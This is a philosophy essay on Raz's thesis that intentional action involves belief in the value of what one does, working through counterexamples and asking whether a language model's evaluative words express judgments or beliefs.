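Someone might accept this account of weighing reasons and still deny that the agent needs any belief about value. In Raz's example, Abe asks Ben why he jumped, and Ben says it was the only way to save his life. If Abe then asks whether there is any good in that, the question seems out of place. Ben's reason was an ordinary fact, that jumping would save his life, and saying that saving his life is good appears to add nothing. So perhaps Ben only needed to believe that he had a reason to jump.

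Raz answers with two variations. In *Torture*, jumping would save Ben's life, but people would immediately seize him, torture him severely and then kill him. In *Betrayal*, he can save his life only by revealing where to find a document that identifies his colleagues in the opposition, whom an evil regime will then torture and kill. Raz supposes that Ben would rightly see no reason to jump in *Torture*, and that in *Betrayal* he would see a reason to save his life and a stronger reason not to. So believing "this will save my life" differs from believing that one has a reason to do it, and even more from believing that this reason is undefeated. When Ben actually jumps, he also believes that his situation is like neither variation. He hasn't considered such possibilities one by one, but he believes in general that he has a reason to save his life and that nothing defeats it.

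To have that belief, Ben must be able to tell whether a fact is a reason, and whether more than one reason bears on an action. Raz argues that this ability depends on some understanding of value. If an action would save Abe's life and also protect a beautiful picture, there are two reasons for it, because it would do good in two ways. People tell reasons apart by what good it would do to act on them, so nobody can master the concept of a reason without some notion of the good.

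Counting facts gives the wrong number of reasons, which is a problem for an opponent who says that there are two reasons only because there are two facts, one about Abe and one about the picture. If jumping will save Ben's life, stop him from dying today and let him see tomorrow, those are three facts on most ways of counting, but Ben would be mistaken to count them as three reasons. To see the mistake, he has to know that they all amount to much the same good. Likewise, an AI agent might tell the trustees that the clinic will relieve suffering, reduce pain and make sick people feel better, and one could check whether it had counted this as one consideration or three.

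This seems the strongest part of the argument, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. Even if Ben needs some understanding of value to have the concept of a reason, it doesn't strictly follow that he believes this particular jump has value. Raz allows for this gap by claiming that if someone believes there is a reason for an action, we may credit him with the belief that the action has some value, unless we have evidence that he lacks that belief. Such evidence would show that he was confused about the concepts. This is a rule for attributing beliefs to people who have the concept of a reason, but we can't use it to determine who has the concept.

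The variations also make the test of weighing more precise, because bad news can either remove a reason or leave it in place and add a reason against acting. Suppose the AI agent learns that the clinic will have no staff and will treat nobody. If it was acting to relieve suffering, it no longer has a reason to pay, like Ben in *Torture*. Suppose instead it learns that building the clinic will pollute the town's water. It still has its reason to pay, but now also has a reason against paying, like Ben in *Betrayal*. The agent might refuse in both cases, so we can learn little from a single refusal. But an agent that still sees a reason to fund the clinic should ask whether the builders could avoid the pollution, go ahead if the harm turns out to be slight, and count the lost treatment as a drawback of refusing. These responses would make no sense if the agent knew the clinic would treat nobody.

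A filter that rejects any proposal with a listed fault would treat both discoveries the same way. A formula that adds up scores for benefits and harms would do better, but few people would say that a formula makes judgments. So an agent that fails the test probably did not take the relief of suffering as its reason, but one that passes may not have done so either. Raz describes weighing as part of what it is for creatures with concepts to find an action worthwhile, and does not offer it as a way to identify such creatures.

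The difference between *Torture* and *Betrayal* also helps us interpret an example of Setiya's that Orsi reports. A father flees a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. He says that he can't justify what he is doing, and that the danger is not a good reason for him to flee, though it is the reason for which he is fleeing. The example seems to refute Raz's thesis only while we leave open which of two things the father means. If he means that his family's danger outweighs his own, he is like Ben in *Betrayal*, and he still sees some good in surviving, which is all that Raz needs. If he means that his survival counts for nothing, as in *Torture*, it is hard to see how, from his point of view, the danger differs from a panic that carried him out of the door.

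Setiya also argues that belief in a good reason cannot explain how people know what they are doing, because someone may believe he has a good reason to do something and yet not do it for that reason. This is true, but it does little to weaken Raz's argument, because Raz uses the belief in value to explain what an intention is and does not need it to be the source of the agent's knowledge.

### Whether value adds anything to reasons

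Raz's opponent can also grant that there is some good in an action exactly when there is a reason for it, but insist that the good is never itself the reason. Philosophers call this the *buck-passing* view because it shifts the role of providing reasons from goodness to other properties. Scanlon (2023) restates the view in reply to Raz in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*. On his account, to call something good is just to say that it has properties that give people reasons to choose it, promote it, admire it or respond favourably in some other way. For example, a carpenter who needs to drive nails has reason to pick a hammer for its weight, balance and smooth handle, and the fact that it is a *good* hammer gives the carpenter no additional reason.

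Scanlon allows that value is sometimes itself the reason for acting. Someone buying a hammer for a friend whose hobby is carpentry won't use it himself, and the right reason for him to buy it is that it has the properties his friend has reason to want. Similarly, a brave person responds to the danger and to what is at stake, and need not think about the value of courage, but parents can raise their children to be brave because courage is valuable. Scanlon concludes that his conflict with Raz is smaller than it first appeared, but he does not think it disappears. He takes Raz to hold that particular forms of value are reasons, which is a stronger claim than the tautology that people have a reason to act only if something provides one.

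Raz deals with buck-passing briefly. He argues that we can establish that surviving, having friends or getting a job is good without asking whether anyone has a reason to bring it about, and that if we then conclude that there is such a reason, that is because these things are valuable. The first point does little to refute Scanlon, who can say that in recognising the value of friendship we already recognise that it has features which call for certain responses, even if we don't think of the word "reason". The second point, that the reasons depend on the value, is the very claim Scanlon denies.

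But the guise of the good doesn't depend on Raz being right in this dispute. If calling an action good is just saying that it has properties that provide reasons for it, then anyone who believes there is a reason for an action already believes, in effect, that it is good in some respect. This buck-passing view would reverse Raz's order of explanation, and those who accept it might prefer to speak of the guise of reasons, as the philosopher Alex Gregory does. They would still have to say that people who act for reasons believe something counts in favour of what they do, and it is just as hard to show that an AI agent has this belief.

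### Treating something as good without believing it good

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman grants that people who want something can be said to regard it as good, but denies that this attitude is a belief or amounts to a judgment about its value. Similarly, people can regard a proposition as true without believing it, as when they fantasise or assume something for the sake of argument. On his view, an attitude is a belief only if the person or their cognitive faculties regulate it with the aim of getting the truth right, for instance by dropping it when the evidence goes against it.

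By the same standard, wanting would be a judgment of value only if people regulated their wants to get right what is really worth bringing about. Velleman thinks they regulate them by what is attainable, since a person can wish for something that seems impossible but can't desire it. Desire therefore justifies acting no more than a fantasy does. In his adaptation of Anscombe's shopping-list example, a list headed "Things to buy" gives nobody grounds for buying anything if its author wrote it as a wish-list to make a lottery bet more exciting.

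Much of this does not apply to Raz's argument, since he does not argue from desires. But people who act for a reason may likewise only treat some feature as making the action good, without believing that it does. Raz accepts that this would not be enough for the guise of the good, and says its defenders must claim that people really have the belief. He thinks the belief shows in what people do, because it helps lead them to act and guides them as they act.

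Velleman's own criterion, that a belief is an attitude people regulate in order to get something right, better supports Raz's claim. By this criterion, a person who would reconsider the worth of his action if he learned of its bad features seems to have a belief about that worth. Raz adds that people who act intentionally recognise that they may be wrong about whether some feature makes the action worth doing, and can distinguish this mistake from disappointment with how the action turned out. Someone who only treated the feature as good, as one might in a game, could not make this mistake.

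Velleman has another argument, this one directly about reasons. He imagines that a profound disappointment has left him in despair. He stays at home, keeps the shades drawn, and smashes some crockery because doing so is utterly worthless. If it seemed like a good thing for someone in his condition to do, he would make a point of not doing it. He still cares about doing what makes sense in light of his despair, so he acts for a reason, but he sees nothing good in the action.

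Raz treats cases like this as exceptions that arise because people who understand a norm can also deliberately invert it, which seems reasonable. The despairing man keeps track of what is good in order to avoid it, and he would stop breaking plates if he learned that doing so was therapeutic. His example counts against the claim that everyone who acts for a reason believes there is some good in the action, but it doesn't support the idea that people can act for reasons without making evaluative judgments, because he relies on such judgments to decide what to do.

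### Belief or appearance

Some defenders of the guise of the good think Raz is wrong to explain it in terms of belief. In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum contrasts versions like Raz's, on which "good" is part of what the person believes, with versions on which it belongs to the attitude itself. The latter rely on a parallel with truth that Anscombe also drew. Just as someone who judges that it is raining needs no further belief about truth, someone who intends to go for a walk needs no further belief that going for a walk is good.

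Tenenbaum thinks the belief version requires richer concepts than many agents have. If every desire involved a belief about value, small children and animals would have no desires, or at least none like ours. The belief version also makes it harder to understand people who act against everything they believe about value. Gary Watson's example is a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, though he sees no value in doing it. If he gives in to the desire, Tenenbaum can say that the blow still appeared good to him, since something can appear good to a person who doesn't believe it is.

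The point about children and animals does not affect the revised thesis, because Raz applies it only to the intentions of those who can recognise value. Raz would probably class the squash player's blow with kicking things in anger, which he regards as less than fully intentional. This reply is less convincing if the player waits until the end of the match and then hits his opponent on purpose. Raz would then have to say that the player sees some good in hitting him, perhaps relief, and is not being honest with himself.

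Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, argues that the attitude version has a worse problem, and begins with a real case. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when it struck him that he should kneel in the road and let an approaching car hit him. He knelt, and the car stopped just in front of him. Some 25 years later he still did not understand why he had done it. The thought that he should kneel had not given him anything he could recognise as his reason, whereas the thought that kneeling was the only way to save five children tied down further along the road would have.

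Boswell concludes that a person who acts for a reason must see some specific kind of good in the action. He uses this to answer Setiya's joke about a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Learning that she considers her love of Sophocles a reason to drink coffee doesn't help us understand her, but we would begin to understand her if she thought that drinking it honoured him.

Defenders of the attitude version therefore have to explain how a desire can present a specific good, and Boswell thinks they face a dilemma. They might say that an appetite presents a treat as tasty. But tastiness is a property of treats, so a person with this attitude takes the treat to be tasty. The value is then part of what he represents, which the attitude version denies. They might instead follow Tenenbaum and say that the value lies in the manner of desiring, as when Sue enviously wants to throw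 stones at another woman's boat. But Sue may not realize she is envious until a friend points it out, and envy she was unaware of cannot have made the action make sense to her.

This is a good argument against the attitude version, but it doesn't establish that the state is a belief. Boswell leaves room for views on which people perceive or feel a specific value, as someone frightened by a growling dog feels that it is dangerous. He also assumes that whatever makes an action intelligible to a person must be conscious, whereas Raz allows that the belief may not be in the person's mind at the time. Dave is also a problem for Raz, at least on his loose 2016 statement, on which it is enough to believe that an action has some good feature, without any view about which. Dave comes close to meeting that condition. Raz would do better to require belief in a specific good, as his own argument about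 telling reasons apart already suggests.

The best ground for thinking that acting on a decision involves a belief in value, rather than an appearance of value, is that deciding involves weighing reasons. Someone who decides for a reason has to be able to revise his view of how much it counts when he learns of something bad in the action, but an appearance can stay the same whatever he learns. Tenenbaum can reply that desires are appearances, while intentions are conclusions that are settled but open to revision. But then the appearance is not enough for acting on a decision, and he has to explain how the conclusion picks out a specific good without including that good in its content, which is the difficulty Boswell raises.

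## Cases where what agents say and what they believe come apart

If acting for a reason involves a belief in value, then people hold many such beliefs without ever expressing them, and some sincerely deny holding them. Raz discusses several such people. He thinks some of them hold the belief anyway and agrees that others lack it, and he has to decide using evidence other than what they say.

Raz allows that a person can believe an action has value without having that belief in mind at the time, so the lack of any such thought doesn't count against their having the belief. For example, Raz believes that his mother was 30 when he was born, though he reckons he had not thought about this for twenty years or more.

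### The miner and the fish

The managers of a coal mine propose to close it, and the miners vote on whether to accept closure with redundancy pay or oppose it. One miner votes to oppose it. When someone suggests that he must have some hope of keeping the mine open, he answers, "No hope. Just principles." He may then insist that his vote does no good at all.

Raz replies that the miner uses "good" for good results, whereas the thesis uses it for anything that makes an action worth doing, including keeping to a sound principle. The miner distinguishes actions that promote good ends from actions that principles require. Raz accepts this distinction but uses "good" for both. This is the easiest of his cases because the miner, unlike Anscombe's man with the saucer of mud, has already said what he sees in acting as he does and objects only to calling it "good".

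Johnny is a harder case. Sitting in the bath, he says "I am a fish" and beats the water with his open palm. When asked why he did that, he says that it's what fish do. Raz lets Johnny be either a child or an adult. A child's shaky grasp of what is good is no special problem for the thesis, because parents routinely credit children with beliefs and concepts that the children only partly have, and children learn partly because their parents do this. An adult Johnny, though, might be baffled by the suggestion that there was some good in beating the water. A long explanation might persuade him, but that would not support Raz's claim, which is that Johnny already believed it when he acted.

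Raz admits that there may be no positive sign of the belief. A defender of the thesis would then have to infer the belief from the fact that Johnny acted intentionally, which looks circular if Johnny's case is supposed to test the thesis. Raz thinks the inference is legitimate but needs other support, because he holds that nobody should attribute a belief on the basis of a single indicator. Two other facts support it. Johnny could have seen an obvious good in pretending to be a fish, which is that it is fun, and no other explanation of his behaviour makes that one unnecessary. In his later paper, Raz adds that someone who understands what makes an action worth doing knows, at least implicitly, that other actions could be worth doing in the same way. If Johnny understands fun, he understands that other games can be fun too, and that this would count in their favour.

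Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, describes a similar character and draws the opposite conclusion. Frances, a young badger in a children's book, likes to make her lunch "come out even". If her sandwich takes twelve bites, she eats her pickle in twelve bites too, so that she finishes everything together. Hawkins agrees that Frances sees something good in the ritual, but thinks it would seriously distort the case to say she believes the ritual has worth, because she could give no reasons for that belief.

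Yet Hawkins also says that Frances enjoys the ritual, and Raz needs little more than that. She must take the enjoyment as counting in favour of this ritual, but she needs no view about the general worth of lunchtime rituals. We could find out whether she does take it that way by telling her that her friends are about to start a game outside. If she hesitates and decides that coming out even isn't worth missing the game for, she is treating the fun as one consideration among others. If she simply keeps eating, Hawkins's description seems better.

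### Jane and Rachel

Acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, Jane goes to her wardrobe, puts on a dress, takes it off and puts it back. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, picks up a tin of pickled gherkins in a supermarket and leaves without paying. Both women know what they are doing and control their movements so as to succeed. But both say they saw no reason to do it, and in these cases Raz believes them.

Raz relies on the same two considerations that supported the attribution to Johnny. Nothing in the situation suggests what good Jane might have seen in wearing a dress for a moment, and the hypnotist's suggestion explains what she did. With Rachel, a critic might object that "kleptomania" only names the behaviour and doesn't explain it. Raz concedes that the condition is poorly understood, but he thinks we know enough to rule out ordinary purposes, since kleptomaniacs often steal things they don't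 need and are eager to get rid of them afterwards.

A rival explanation does not always count against the belief. Jill killed Jim for the inheritance, even though her jealousy also helped to explain why she did it. Suppose the hypnotist had instead convinced Jane that the dress had a stain she could see only by trying it on. His suggestion would still explain why she went to the wardrobe, but she would also have gone there for a reason. So an outside cause counts against a belief in value only if it produces the behaviour without that belief, as when the suggestion sends Jane to the wardrobe directly.

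Raz considers Jane and Rachel real exceptions to his thesis, but he doesn't think they damage it. The hypnotist and the illness each impose a goal on one of the women from outside, so neither woman sees any good in what she does, and their actions are not completely their own. Raz concludes that the women act intentionally in some respects and not in others.

### Jamie at the window

An accident outside Jamie's window has left people with horrible injuries. Jamie can't help them and knows that the sight will disgust him, but he goes to the window and looks, and feels physically ill. He says there was nothing good about looking. Unlike Rachel, he could have resisted the urge, much as someone with a sweet tooth could refuse another piece of chocolate that will make him feel sick.

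Raz gives two incompatible explanations of Jamie's case. He first suggests that Jamie really believes he has no reason to look, because he is confused about what reasons are and doesn't see that satisfying an urge can be one. This makes Jamie an exception, though a harmless one, since anyone who can use a concept can also misuse it. Later in the same paper, Raz says that Jamie does believe there is some good in looking. It will relieve the tension of wondering what the scene is like, and it will probably give him some pleasure, which he doesn't want to understand. Jamie denies all this because he disapproves of what he is doing and is not completely honest with himself.

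The second account is true of many people who stare at accidents. But it is dangerous as a general method, because a defender who can dismiss one sincere denial as dishonest can dismiss every other. We would want independent evidence that Jamie was hiding something, such as his telling his wife that he was only checking whether the ambulance had come, or stepping back from the window when she walked in. Raz mentions nothing like this. He relies on the fact that Jamie could have resisted and didn't. That shows that Jamie acted intentionally, but unless the thesis is correct, it doesn't show that he saw some good in looking.

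Hawkins raises another difficulty for this kind of explanation, using Gary Watson's example of an exhausted mother who is bathing a baby that will not stop crying and for a moment wants to drown it. Hawkins objects that explaining her desire by a belief that relief from the crying would be good changes its object, since she was tempted to drown the baby, not to get some peace. The example doesn't count against Raz's thesis as long as the mother doesn't act, because the thesis concerns intentions and she has only a desire. But Jamie acted on his desire to look at the injured people, and if Raz says that he looked in order to get rid of the urge, Raz also changes what Jamie wanted. Raz's appeal to pleasure works better, because Jamie would find the pleasure in the looking itself.

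### Brian and "it just is"

Brian is punching and kicking a person in the street. He explains that the victim is a foreigner, and when someone asks why that is a reason, he replies, "It just is." He has no further thoughts on the subject. It was easy to see what good Jill saw in killing for her inheritance, because the inheritance was at least worth having, but the fact Brian cites has no value at all.

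Raz still credits Brian with a belief in the value of what he is doing, because Brian treats his victim's foreignness as people treat reasons. Brian recognises other reasons too, and can work out which prevails when they conflict. He might leave a foreigner alone if the man were married to his sister, and feel that he had overlooked something for her sake. Patient questioning would reveal many such judgments, and with them the terms that best describe what Brian sees as good.

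Some racists have more to say about racial purity. One may claim that mixing races leads to strife, or that it keeps members of both races from developing talents peculiar to their own. He is wrong about the facts, but he has connected racial purity with things that really are good, such as peace and the use of one's talents. Another may hold that racial purity matters in itself and refuse to defend it by mentioning anything else. Raz looks at how this second racist responds to questions of consistency. Suppose someone points out that his demands for purity conflict with his loyalty to his family. He may insist that there is no conflict, and may be impossible to convince. But if he accepts that a conflict would be a problem for him, he is treating racial purity as something that bears on whether his actions are worth doing.

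Even if Brian had answered with a shrug, his choices would still show what he weighed against what. An agent can therefore hold an evaluative judgment without stating an evaluation, and a lack of good explanations is not by itself a reason to deny that it has one.

But a racist might not care whether his reasons are consistent with anything else, and might follow fixed rules of priority so that he never has to weigh one consideration against another. Raz admits that in such a case he would have to fall back on his general argument for the thesis.

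### Doing something because it is bad

All these people either see some good in what they do or see neither good nor bad in it. Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979), as Yao summarises it in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (2019), gives realistic descriptions of people who do not seem to act under the guise of the good at all. A person in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something valuable to himself or to others, and may choose whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do. Stocker considers the guise of the good thesis "clearly and simply false".

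The most famous example is much older. In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls robbing a neighbour's pear tree one night with some friends when he was fifteen. He had better pears at home, and the boys barely tasted the stolen ones before throwing the rest to the pigs. Augustine writes that he had loved the theft only for its own sake, but he also suggests that he was playing at a freedom from law that belongs to God alone, and that he wanted his friends' approval and was ashamed of not being shameless. Aquinas argued from this that the boy's real aim was something he saw as good, such as fitting in with his friends or breaking a rule, and that he willed the theft only as a means to it.

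The Augustine scholar Robert O'Connell noticed that the two explanations are in tension, since we wouldn't expect a boy out to prove his independence to give in to his friends. People do have mixed motives, so both may be partly right. But Augustine easily found two plausible goods, and either would make sense of the theft whether or not it moved him, so finding one proves little about why he acted. His remark that he would never have done it alone is better evidence, because it is about what would have stopped him. It suggests that the company mattered to him, and gives much less support to the idea that he wanted to be like God.

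In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz distinguishes two claims that examples like these might support. On the *motive version*, the features that make an action bad can move people with no relevant false beliefs to do it, whether or not they know that this is what moves them. On the *normative version*, people can believe that an action is bad and take its badness as their reason for doing it. Raz accepts the motive version. It does not conflict with his thesis, because a motive can move people without their seeing it as a reason.

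Motives can also work by producing false beliefs about reasons. Suppose someone injures a man through no fault of their own, and the man's desire for revenge leads him to believe that the injury was deliberate. He now thinks he has a reason to retaliate, so he retaliates. Raz calls this a *masking belief* because its role is to hide the man's real motive from him. If asked why he retaliated, the man would sincerely give a reason that is not the true explanation. The case is awkward for Raz's thesis, which requires people to act both in the belief that there is some good in the action and because of that belief. The man meets the first condition, but it is unclear whether he meets the second. Raz thinks it matters little which answer we choose.

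The normative version would conflict with the thesis, and Raz is less sure about it. If a person who has never thought about what a reason is says he is doing something because it is bad, Raz thinks we must look for a different reason. He may enjoy harming someone, or want to shock people who disapprove. But a person who has thought about reasons might set out to defy the concept, as someone might want to add one to one without getting two. Raz calls this person a Luciferian. The Luciferian knows that badness is not a reason and tries to make it one by acting on it.

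Raz thinks we understand the Luciferian in a way, whereas we make nothing of a sentence like "Saturday is in bed." This is his answer to the objection that the Luciferian's aim has no content and that he is "merely verbalizing" in grammatical sentences. Raz leaves two possibilities open. The Luciferian may really come to believe that the badness of his action is a reason for it, in which case the normative version is true and the thesis has to allow an exception for him. Or he may only be deceiving himself, in which case an urge to defy moves him and the belief merely lets him think that he has succeeded.

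Raz's treatment of people who have not reflected on reasons seems too quick. Stocker's man in a foul mood has probably never thought about the concept of a reason, and he need not enjoy destroying things or want to shock anyone. If he kicks a door, Raz can say that he has partly lost control. That explanation is less convincing if he spends an afternoon carefully taking apart a model ship he built with his daughter. *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad* argues that such cases are difficult mainly for versions like Raz's, and that the attitude version leaves more room for people to act on what they conceive to be bad.

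### Whether any example could refute the thesis

A sceptic may suspect that Raz can explain away any counterexample. He can say that the miner who denies that his vote does any good is using "good" differently, and that Jamie is being dishonest with himself when he denies that there was anything good in looking. He can agree with Rachel that she saw no reason, but say that her action was not fully intentional.

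Raz answers that a thesis about action should not even be meant to hold without exception. But he requires defenders to explain why an exceptional case is defective or deviant, not just declare it exceptional. He gave such an explanation for idle acts, and the hypnotist's influence on Jane provides one for her case. The thesis would therefore be in doubt if people commonly planned actions in which they saw nothing good, while in full control of themselves and without confusion, self-deception or defiance of a norm.

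Whether this answers the sceptic depends on where the evidence of a defect comes from. We know from studying kleptomania that Rachel's control is impaired, and we would know it even if she had said nothing about her reasons. The only evidence that Jamie is confused or dishonest is that he denies what, according to the thesis, he believes. Raz also holds that anyone who separates reasons from value is conceptually confused, and that this confusion, if serious, makes an action deviant. If he is right, no example of such a person could count against the thesis. Support for the thesis would then have to come from the argument that connects the two concepts, and the examples could only illustrate it.

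The comparison with "birds lay eggs" also allows for exceptions, but Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, points out that when a seagull lays no eggs, something about its genes or environment explains why. Rational agents as such have no particular physiology or habitat that could explain an exception like Milton's Satan. The philosopher David Sussman suggests that perverse agents undermine themselves, because rejecting all justification cuts them off from the social life that sustains the ability to act. Setiya asks in reply why there couldn't be a thriving community of such agents.

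According to Yao, some defenders go further and say that the thesis describes only the form of human action and places no limits on what people can want, which would make examples like Stocker's irrelevant. Yao objects that people often accept the thesis because it seems to separate desires we can understand from ones we can't, like the desire for a saucer of mud. It can do this only if it limits what people can see in the things they want, in which case such examples are relevant. Yao proposes instead that human beings desire only what naturally attracts them, which includes much that does not even seem good. This would make Jamie easy to understand, since gruesome sights do attract people. Raz could answer that the attraction explains Jamie's urge but not why he decided to give in to it.

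In *All for the Good*, Oderberg (2015) defends the thesis, but he expects disputes about how to interpret counterexamples to end in stalemate. He does not think that reflection on the concept of agency can settle the matter either, so he bases the thesis on a general theory in which the good of a living thing is the fulfilment of its natural tendencies. He may be right that cases like Jamie's lead to stalemate, since each side can describe the same facts in its own way. But some examples have been useful. Raz restricted his thesis to independent intentions because of people who idly stroke their hair.

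### Alien cultures and empty words

After discussing the racist who never weighs his reasons, Raz imagines a culture thoroughly alien to us, whose people state their reasons using concepts that have no equivalents among our own. He can't give an example, and he allows that no human culture could be like this. An observer would not know what good to ascribe to these people and could not follow any arguments they had about consistency. Raz still applies the thesis to them because they use concepts and sometimes act with independent intentions, which he thinks is enough given his general argument.

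Raz anticipates the objection that he is imposing our concepts on people they do not suit. He replies that he can say the members of a culture see some good in what they do without claiming to understand the culture or saying what that good is. He takes a similar view of Moulay Ismail, a Moroccan sultan who supposedly compared his subjects to rats in a basket that would gnaw their way out if he stopped shaking it. Raz admits that he cannot understand many of the sultan's actions, but thinks the thesis was true of him because the sultan commonly acted with independent intentions.

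In both cases Raz can assume he is dealing with agents. The sultan was a human being, and Raz stipulates that the people of the alien culture use concepts and form intentions. His argument therefore can't show whether an unfamiliar system, such as the AI agent that paid for the clinic, uses concepts or forms intentions. It shows at most that strangeness alone would not exempt such a system from the thesis. Raz says that the alien culture can't be a counterexample because we don't understand it, but this also rules it out as evidence for the thesis.

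We understand the AI agent's letter to the trustees, but we don't know whether anything in the agent corresponds to it. The alien culture is the opposite case, because we know its people are agents but can't understand their reasons. The miner and Brian had beliefs about value that they could not or would not put into words. An AI system might instead make evaluative statements without holding any belief about value, as a tourist can read aloud from a phrasebook that the local wine is superb without knowing what the sentence means.

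Checking whether a speaker's words match their actions would not be enough to show whether they believe what they say. *Evaluation without Motivation?* (Tenenbaum 2009) discusses accidie, a condition in which a person supposedly still accepts that various things are good but has no motivation to pursue any of them. Such a person may sincerely say that something is good and do nothing about it. Words can also match an action without expressing a belief. The hypnotist could have had Jane say, as she took the dress from the wardrobe, that it would be good to see whether it still fitted her. She would have given a sensible reason for what she was doing, but the suggestion alone would have produced both the sentence and the action.

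## Whether a language model's evaluative words express a judgment

Anscombe describes a man who wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is desirable about it. If someone asks a language model why it wants one, it can write that the mud is cool to the touch, that it comes from a river with happy associations, or that a potter could test a glaze on it. Any of these answers would be a desirability characterization and would satisfy the listener in Anscombe's example. If someone asks the model why it doesn't want one, it can write just as fluently that mud stains, smells and dries out.

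The listener was testing whether a claim to want something made sense. Passing that test removes only one ground for doubt. We may have other evidence that a person wants the mud, such as his going to the river bank with a saucer. If a model can pass the test both when it claims to want the mud and when it claims not to, its passing is no evidence of either, because it would pass even if it wanted nothing.

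Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* distinguishes intelligible text from meaningful text. Text is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. If wind blew sand into the shape of an English sentence, the sentence would be intelligible but would not mean anything. The AI agent's letter to the trustees is intelligible, but that doesn't settle whether it means anything apart from what the trustees read into it. Even a meaningful letter might not express the agent's judgment.

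### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models lack those intentions. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there, while everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment. Her listeners take her to mean the equipment, but most people would still judge that she said something false. So what she said depends on what she intended.

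Evaluative words also need something in the agent to settle what they mean. If the agent writes that the clinic was "the better choice", it might mean better for the town, for the charity's reputation or for next year's budget. If nothing in the agent determines which, then on this view it has said nothing definite. The trustees supply the meaning themselves, as a walker might on finding an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning*.

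They require only modest intentions. Sita's thought about a flying mammal must explain why she said "bat", but she need not think about conventions or her own meaning. They deny that anything similar happens in a language model, partly because the model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is in question. They add that training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, and that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans without any sign of what its numbers stand for.

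The point about "bat" is true only of the first step of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network then revises the numbers for each token at every layer, using information from the tokens before it. By the later layers, "bat" in an answer about flying mammals can have quite different numbers from "bat" in an answer about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the numbers still need to be interpreted, even when they differ. But on their own account, Sita's implicit beliefs represent things partly because states inside her correlate systematically with those things. Researchers can investigate whether states inside a model do so as well, but we can't settle the question by describing how the model splits up text.

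Their conclusion would also leave the question of judgment partly open. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who, much like the tourist with the phrasebook, says French sentences without knowing any French. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person plainly has a mind. Similarly, if the agent's letter were meaningless, it could not express a judgment, but the agent might still have made one.

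### Meaning borrowed from people

Text can also have meaning even if the thing that produced it had no intentions. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, because the biographer used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning. They use the concept to defend the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or desires.

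The difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this by considering simpler programs. A program that copies single words at random from existing text would produce meaningful words, but any sentence it produced would be an accident, like the writing in the sand. A program that replaces the names in existing sentences with other names might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original's structure. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale, since models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

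Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the models respond only to statistical patterns. If a community used the same sentences as English speakers but meant very different things by them, a model trained on its writing would be identical to one trained on ours. That seems right, but the community's members would understand their sentences as well as we understand ours. The example changes what the text means without making it less intelligible, so it does not show that models fail to preserve intelligibility.

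If this account is correct, the agent's letter may be meaningful, and even true, although the agent has judged nothing. Similarly, a photocopied reference is still a recommendation, even though the photocopier has no opinion of the candidate.

The account runs into trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have borrowed that reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. Nor can it easily have come from other people's intentions:

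- The raters who helped to train the model can't be the source if models without that stage of training can also do the task.
- The developers might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The request might have come from a program that generates prompts at random, with no user behind it.
- If readers could supply the reference, then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and who croaked only before wet days, would be speaking English.

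The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have intentions. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the reply that such names do not really refer to anyone.

This problem hardly affects the letter to the trustees, because "relieve", "suffering" and "better" are common in human writing and can get their meaning from that use. If a model invented a word for some merit of clinics that had no name, we might have evidence that it intended the word to stand for that merit, but not that it believed the merit counted in favour of funding a clinic.

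### Attributing beliefs and desires

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. We can predict an apple's fall better from gravity than by supposing that the apple wants to reach the ground. But supposing that a friend wants coffee lets us predict a good deal that nobody could predict from atomic physics. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will write that Lu holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what the user said, whereas calculating it from billions of numbers would be impractical.

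Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, accepts this approach to give models the benefit of the doubt, and grants them many beliefs but only one basic desire. Frankish asked an early version of ChatGPT where Balzac married, whether he was in Rome that day, where his bride was, and which town a fan called Sally should visit. Attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, predicted its answers well, although in another trial it said Paris. The model's one basic desire is to play what Frankish calls the *chat game*, which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards. A chess computer similarly wants to play chess, but not for fun or the thrill of competition. So, according to Frankish, language models do not assert, advise or warn, even when they produce the words people use to do so.

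On this view, the agent may well believe that the clinic will relieve more suffering. It may even believe that relieving suffering is good, if that helps predict what it writes. But it writes the sentence because the sentence is a suitable move in the game. Raz's thesis holds only if people act because they believe what they do is valuable, and here that belief would at most help the agent choose its words.

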